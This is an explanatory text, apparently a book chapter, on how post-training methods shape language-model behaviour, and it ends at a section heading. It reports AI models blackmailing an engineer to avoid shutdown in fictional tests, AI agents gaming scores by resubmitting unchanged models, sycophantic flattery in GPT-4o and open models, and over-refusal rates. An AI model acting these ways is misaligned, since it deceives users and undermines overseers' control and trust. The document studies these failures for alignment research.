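If an AI judge follows a written rule, its scores need not reflect the raters' tastes. In the Great Wall example, a judge that followed a rule against endorsing false claims would score agreement below both corrections, so RLHF would make agreement less common instead of more common. Real judges have to be tested to see whether they apply their rules accurately, and OpenAI's work on safety rules offers the most detailed evidence.

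### Rules as rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge a lot of discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore broke a safety policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it refuses or that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

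$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mainly the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank synthetic answers in the order the policy requires.

In this example with invented numbers, the weight is 5 for refusing and −2 for criticising the user, and the grader is certain of every statement.

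| Reply to a request for help with a crime | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |

For a harmless request, another set of weights rewards helping and penalises refusal.

To build a baseline model, annotators who knew the same policy well rated four answers to each of about 6,700 safety prompts, and the team trained the model on those ratings in the usual way. The team used the same prompts for the rule-based model but labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. Researchers then judged both models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

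| Training data | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Training with the rules avoided most of the over-refusal but led to more unsafe answers than training with human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, about 4% of the rule-based model's answers contained unsafe content by an automatic measure, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. Whether the rules are an improvement depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal.

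The human baseline also depended heavily on the mix of examples in its data. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless test prompt because the comparisons for such prompts included too few badly rated refusals. In another experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US. Detailed rules reduce the influence of such rater preferences, but they need a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%, and models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

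### Reasoning from a written policy

Rule-based rewards score answers against a written policy that the model in training never reads. In *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model learns the policy's content and reasons from it before answering.

People write the safety policy, but a reasoning model writes the example answers used for training. The developers give the model a prompt together with the relevant policy, and it works through how the policy applies before answering. A judge that also has the policy grades the results, and the developers keep the best. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge scores answers against the policy.

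Guan and colleagues reported that o1, a reasoning model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This is weak evidence about the method, because the two models differ in far more than their safety training. Nguyen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of a similar idea on small models, and found that adding reasoning to the SFT examples nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma.

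Deliberative alignment leaves some effects of earlier training in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for a different problem.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas while working as agents. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated and reduced this behaviour in Claude.

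They considered three explanations for this behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Safety training also might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

They now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools, while the tests used the model as an agent. A dramatic test scenario can also read like the opening of a story, and many science fiction stories feature an AI that behaves badly. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. This difference would be expected if safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general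 idea of an AI.

The case against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during later reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without their new data. That reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result counts against the idea that safety rewards encouraged blackmail, but it hardly tests whether training for skills such as coding did.

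### Demonstrations and reasons

The team first tried training the model on examples of good conduct in similar situations. It had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, then used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the RLHF reward model worked even worse, apparently because that reward model was also bad at evaluating conduct in these situations.

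The team then improved the answers by giving the model an extra instruction while it generated the transcripts, such as to consider its role carefully and act openly. The team removed this instruction before training. The assistant in the transcripts still resisted the temptation, but it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on the best of these data sets cut the rate of misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

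One variation works like inoculation prompting in reverse. During training, the team placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers, and this reduced misconduct more. Good conduct is presumably less expected after such an instruction, so the model learns more from it.

The most efficient training data was a set of "difficult advice" conversations, which were quite unlike the tests. In these, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests.

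The quality of the answers mattered most. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Skipping this step raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%, while skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it to 2%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their results support this, but the better answers probably also differed in care, detail and closeness to the constitution. No experiment added reasons while holding everything else constant. All these runs used SFT, yet their results ranged from about 1% to 19%, which shows how much the data alone can matter.

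### When training resembles the test

Training a model on scenarios close to a test can make the test less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic dilemmas, its rate of blackmail in the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas.

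Those two models differ in many ways, but a more controlled comparison gave a similar result. The team ran a broader automated audit on experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The version trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of those trained on scenarios that resembled the tests.

### Documents about the constitution, and fiction

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how a base model predicts an AI will behave, before the model is trained to chat. Anthropic's constitution, once a list of 16 principles, is now a much fuller account of how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Claude wrote documents about it in the style of ordinary web text, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, some of them critical. It also wrote stories in which an AI behaves well, many of them about difficult everyday conversations.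 The stories did not target the blackmail test.

A base model learned to predict this text, then went through SFT on general chats. Its blackmail rate was 19% with a large collection of documents and stories, compared with 65% without them. These figures cover only the blackmail test and models with little chat training, so they are not comparable with the 22% and 15% above. Adding about 12,000 stories written to show psychological skills, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

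Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the same material rewritten as question-and-answer chats. But even the models trained on documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the Claude character, and found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5.

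To test whether the benefits would last, the team gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the benefits would survive rewards for the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

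The team also made the safety tasks more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to ordinary chat tasks, although none of the tasks needed the tools. Scores on the misconduct tests then improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied the methods from this research to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the tests for blackmail and similar conduct.

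### Safety text at the end of pretraining

The idea of shaping behaviour before post-training is older. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues found that models satisfied preferences much better when they were trained with feedback throughout pretraining, as in conditional training, than when feedback was used only in fine-tuning. Their models were tiny by current standards.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last text used in a model's pretraining affects what it learns or forgets in post-training. They took an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, and made six copies. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts,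 much like the material in constitutional AI. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

After SFT, the safety copy did not refuse harmful requests more often than the web copy. DPO, which here rewarded general helpfulness, lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The two copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

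The safety text had to come last to protect refusals well. On one test, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 2.6 points when the safety text came after a similar amount of web text, but by 12.7 points when it came before. The protection also shrank with the amount of safety text, from 9.1 points when it amounted to 1% of earlier pretraining to about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The text made refusal more durable but not more accurate, since the copy trained on it refused more harmless requests. That copy also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

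One copy trained on discussion of how AI should behave, including text from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, but gained almost no protection. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with documents about its constitution, but the studies measured different behaviours in very different models. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model was learning to play.

So two models that behave alike after SFT can respond differently to the same DPO run. This may be one reason training methods rank differently across model families.

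### AI agents that design the training

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods, not just write or judge answers. (This is not the Chen who reanalysed PRISM.) The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed methods, built the data and trained small open models for about 30 minutes at a time. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or train on answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the trained models' general abilities.

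The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect score. Reward hacking improved most and sycophancy least. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

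The agents chose different training methods for different behaviours. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents switched from SFT to preference training when it scored better. When the researchers restricted either the objective or the data, they found that the objective mattered more. In comparisons by Ivison and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, the data had the larger effect. But the result favouring the objective comes from a single run on a small model with a very short training time.

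In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best data set, with around 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. Anthropic describes the new data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to address far more than ten failures, and the checkpoint had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so Kutasov and colleagues' warning about training close to the test applies. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

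### Who writes the principles

People still decide what counts as good behaviour, even when AI judges do most of the rating. Bai and colleagues described their choice of 16 principles as ad hoc and thought a larger group should develop future ones. Mu and colleagues assumed the relevant people had already agreed on a policy.

Written principles replace thousands of separate choices by raters with a text by a few authors. Outsiders can read the text if it is published, and the developer can change it without collecting new ratings. But its authors can overlook things as easily as a majority of raters. In the college admissions example, a principle about helping low-income students could correct the bias towards wealthier users, but only if the authors thought to include it.

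OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec. OpenAI writes it and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI has said that it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. That would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

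OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions are silent. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI also said that its current models do not fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring training methods to help models internalise the principles. This plan resembles Anthropic's effort to teach reasons, but so far it provides no evidence that the approach works.

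In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach what the spec requires in difficult cases. If Anthropic's results carry over to OpenAI's models, this is a serious weakness, because the most efficient training data in *Teaching Claude Why* was careful answers to difficult cases.

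## Open models measured after each training stage

Anthropic and OpenAI release only finished models, so outsiders cannot see which stage of training produced a behaviour. A few other developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, along with most of the training data. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to see when a behaviour first appears. If a model already flatters users before preference training begins, that stage did not introduce the behaviour. This method needs no new training runs. It is less useful for finding out why a behaviour changed than when, because each stage changes both the data and the objective.

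### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the checkpoints of three such models: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. (This is not the Yang who compared the ideal targets of DPO and RLHF.)

The models took three tests. In the pushback test, a model that has answered a maths or medical question correctly is told that another answer is right. The strongest version of this claim cites an invented journal article. In half the trials, the claim appears in a new conversation, before the question. The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's views would agree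 with them about 50% of the time. The advice test covers personal problems and doubtful assumptions, and GPT-4o judges whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should question.

The table gives six of the nine comparisons. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
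| Pushback, Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised four scores by an average of 4.2 points, lowered four and left one unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT do most to establish sycophancy, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

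The 92% figure understates the role of preference training on the opinion test, because an unbiased model would score 50%, not zero. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later bias after SFT. Its score rose 21.4 points between the base and final models, and DPO accounted for 7.2 of them. The overall average also hides a difference between model families, since all three of Olmo 3's scores rose at the preference stage.

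Averages within a test can also hide large changes. Some of the advice prompts are forum posts whose writer readers had judged to be in the wrong. On these, DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to validate the writer (from 74% to 88%) and to avoid direct guidance (from 66% to 84%), but less likely to accept the writer's account of the situation (from 88% to 70%). When SmolLM3 had to give a one-word verdict on the same posts, it sided with the writer 82% of the time after SFT and 54% after preference training.

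The largest rise after SFT came in Olmo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when its opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Its score on political questions rose from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues do not explain why this stage would make the model more agreeable.

The base models' scores are the least reliable. These models had no chat template, so they needed different prompts, and on the advice test only 15 to 48% of their answers were coherent and relevant. The rise between the base model and SFT may therefore partly reflect the model learning to give coherent, relevant answers.

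### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues next tried to find which training data had made the models sycophantic. For each of 450 items from the opinion test, they recorded each model's activations for an answer that agreed with the user and for one that disagreed. The average difference between the two gave a direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activations as it wrote raised an AI judge's sycophancy rating of its answers from 23 to 50 out of 100, while random directions had little effect. The effect on Tülu 3 was similar, but Olmo 3's rating barely moved, from 27 to 28.

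They then ran samples of the training data through each finished model and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction. SFT data and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in Olmo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring data sets for each model were all SFT sets, so they suggest that SFT exposes the models to the most sycophancy.

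This is weaker evidence than the tests of behaviour. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring data sets are mostly maths and programming exercises, which seem unlikely to teach flattery. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly measure a friendly tone.

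Counting examples is also a poor way to compare SFT with DPO, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. In all three models, the chosen answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data pushed the models towards whatever the direction measures.

### A larger effect in the same model

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a much bigger change at Olmo 3's DPO stage. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an angry demand for a correction. Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The final stage changed that rate very little.

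The researchers traced most of the rise to pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

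The data contain hardly any examples of the behaviour. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involve a user making a factual correction, and none shows the model wrongly giving in. Chosen answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most likely to cause the behaviour made little difference. DPO therefore seems to have passed on a tendency of the larger Qwen model through many small differences in how the two models write.

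Both the training objective and the data affected the rise. SFT on the same chosen answers produced less than half the rise that DPO did, while six other methods that also learn from rejected answers, including ORPO, produced at least as large a rise as DPO. Tülu 3's own DPO stage slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave in, as in Yang and colleagues' test. When the researchers replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate.

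The two studies used different objections, which helps explain why one found a rise of 20 points in Olmo 3 and the other a rise of 3. Yang and colleagues always named a wrong answer and sometimes supplied fake evidence for it. The SFT model already gave in to these objections 60% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

### Following a claim and abandoning an answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a more general reason why such studies disagree. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim pushes it by more than its own answer's lead over the user's suggestion, with both measured in log-odds. If the lead is 1 and the push is 2, the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 4 and leaves the push at 2, the model keeps its answer, although the user influences it as much as before.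 Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, so a model that changes its answers less often may simply have become more confident.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already leaned towards a claim placed before the question, and a claim from a professor moved it more than one from an unreliable stranger. By contrast, the three base models they could test in conversation kept most of their correct answers after an objection that gave no reason, and every post-trained model gave up more than its base did. This behaviour was present by the end of SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

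The post-trained models switched answers more often when the user suggested a specific wrong one. After a reply such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong, they switched on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo 2 switched on all the questions it had been most certain about, at every stage of its post-training. Switching regardless of how certain the model had been looks more like obedience than a reaction to evidence.

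*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found that most gave in to objections before post-training. The apparent conflict with the findings above may come from the study's method. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, as a verdict on a short moral story, such as one in which someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. A model may readily drop a verdict that it never reached on its own. At the end of the first stage of its pretraining, Olmo 3 dropped the verdict 46% of the time even when the user said something neutral.

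The timing is still informative, because Huang and Cai subtracted the changes that followed a neutral remark. In Olmo 3, the extra effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction data was introduced late in pretraining. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed small until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

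### When character traits form

A model may be able to portray a flatterer long before it flatters users. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. They took 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3's pretraining and had each one continue text about a character called Alex, who was described as having either a trait or its opposite. For each trait, they used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's direction.

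Usable directions for traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the researchers could not check because the model did not yet write coherently enough. Evil was easy to detect almost from the start, while humour had barely emerged when pretraining ended. The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means identical). Adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations still made it express the traits more. The main results also held in Apertus, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

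Post-training therefore did not have to create sycophancy from nothing, but it did change how easily researchers could bring the trait out. SFT made Olmo 3 harder to steer towards rudeness but not towards the other traits, and DPO then made it harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. The same DPO stage also made the model give in to objections more often. These results are compatible because steering measures how strongly a model expresses a trait when researchers force it in that direction, not what it does when a user disagrees.

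### Where variety disappears

Output diversity also depends on more than the preference stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three branches of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model. The Think branch reasons at length before it answers. The Instruct branch answers directly. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and are trained only with reinforcement learning, with rewards for areas such as mathematics or code. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

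| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct mainly to the SFT data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the 2.3 million reasoning examples for Think, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Differences in SFT data could also explain why Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety at the reinforcement learning stage instead. Their SFT model was trained on summaries by many people, so its outputs were more varied before reinforcement learning began.

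However, the Instruct figure for SFT combines two rounds of training. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the variety, and restored some of it. SFT on the Instruct data alone might have led to a loss of more or less than 38%.

Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, but this only partly explains why DPO had so little effect on it. DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, 11% compared with 37% for Instruct. The two DPO stages used different data too. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and extra pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

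Training reduced variety in meaning more than in wording. For stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Preventing Think from reasoning before it answered made it less accurate but restored almost no variety, so the long reasoning did not cause the loss of variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it did not hurt users. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the decline remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

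The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better. An AI judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model. The RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They seem to have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

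### The first stage gets the credit

Measuring a model after each training stage is biased towards attributing changes to the earlier stages. Suppose that SFT and preference training would each raise a model's sycophancy score from 50% to 90% if used alone. Whichever came first would appear to cause the whole rise, and the other would appear to have no effect. Only a run that skipped or reordered stages could separate their effects. RL-Zero is such a run for the effect of reinforcement learning on variety, but Yang and colleagues had no model that applied preference training directly to the base model.

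SFT data can also carry the effects of someone else's preference training. For example, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained on preferences, wrote some of the examples in Olmo 3's Instruct data. In the Great Wall example, RLHF at β = 1 raised the rate of agreement from 20% to 41%. If a developer then used that model's answers for SFT, a student model that imitated them perfectly would also agree 41% of the time. Someone who tested the student after each training stage would attribute the rise to SFT, although it began with the earlier model's raters.

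Even the base models may reflect some of this influence. The late part of Olmo 3's pretraining included Tülu 3's SFT data as plain text, along with reasoning written by other chatbots. Huang and Cai saw the model become much more likely to change its verdict during this period.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify such inherited preferences. As a first check, they scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies, with one reply in each pair preferred by users, and found that these pairs pointed less towards sycophancy than either the SFT data or the preference data. But people and chatbots write so differently that the result may reflect style.

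They also found that, on the open-ended advice questions, human answers validated the user's feelings 19% of the time, compared with 65 to 84% for the three SFT models. The models therefore probably didn't learn the habit from ordinary human advice, but they may have learned it from earlier chatbots' answers. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could do so by fine-tuning two copies of a base model, one on answers written by people and the other on answers from a preference-trained model.

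### What was missing from the preference stage

None of the three models in Yang and colleagues' study went through classic RLHF. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a close relative called APO, so training could not exploit the errors of a reward model trained on human comparisons. For Olmo 3, GPT-4.1 or a rule based on model size determined which answers counted as better, and a GPT model judged Tülu 3's pairs. SmolLM3 reused material from Tülu 3's preference data, so the nine comparisons are not fully independent. They show that some recent preference pipelines deserve little of the blame, but they provide little evidence about the effect of human raters.

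The results are also compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement on some prompts but not most. Their amplification theorem implies that RLHF could then raise or lower a test's average score, depending on which prompts the test contains.

Olmo 3's preference data, by contrast, favour answers that don't endorse false claims. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's premise, that answer was chosen 11% of the time if the premise was false and 87% of the time if it was true. Because these judgements rewarded accuracy more than agreement, they could not show what happens when raters prefer to hear that they are right.

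Training can also change which cases a model gives in on without much changing how much it gives in overall. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict which moral stories would make the finished model change its verdict under pressure, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already predicted. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the error left by the no-pressure prediction, and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training had helped determine which stories made the model give in, even though the typical model in their study changed by only 11 percentage points, up or down, in how much it gave in overall.

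## Behaviour problems traced in deployed chatbots

A company investigating a fault in its own chatbot can examine the reward signals, the answers its models wrote during training, and what users see. Outsiders cannot, so a published investigation can be unusually good evidence of how a reward affects a model at full scale. But the company's aim is to fix the fault, so it seldom trains the model again in another way to see whether the fault would still appear. It also chooses what to publish. OpenAI released its accounts of GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblins after users had noticed both problems. Companies are presumably less likely to publish accounts of faults that users miss or that nobody can explain.

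### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

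OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the reward changed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

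This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. In the Great Wall example, suppose the primary reward gives the plain correction 0, the tactful correction 1 and agreement −1, while a reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives them 0, 1 and 3. With the primary reward alone and β = 1, the ideal policy agrees with the false belief 5% of the time. If the training reward is the average of the two, agreement and the tactful correction both score 1, and the policy agrees 29% of the time. That is more than the reference model's 20%, so training now increases sycophancy instead of reducing it.

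Besides the thumbs data, the update included changes to the use of memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. OpenAI reported no training runs that left out one change at a time to isolate its effect. Restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced answers, which supports the broader conclusion that something in the update caused the flattery.

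Some retellings sound more certain than OpenAI's longer account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That is close to OpenAI's first explanation, but in the longer account the company said only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

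### Why the tests did not stop the release

The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the automated tests the company used to approve releases measured it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some said it felt slightly off, but they had not been told to look for sycophancy, and several were more worried about the model's tone.

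The third check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

An A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward was also based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in the test, even if its answers have only become more flattering. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model similarly could not detect a bias that it shared with the proxies. A measure not used in training, such as a test in which users state false beliefs, would have been more likely to catch the fault.

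After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that personality problems could now block a launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests that this could help, but only if users eventually find out whether the advice was good.

### The goblins

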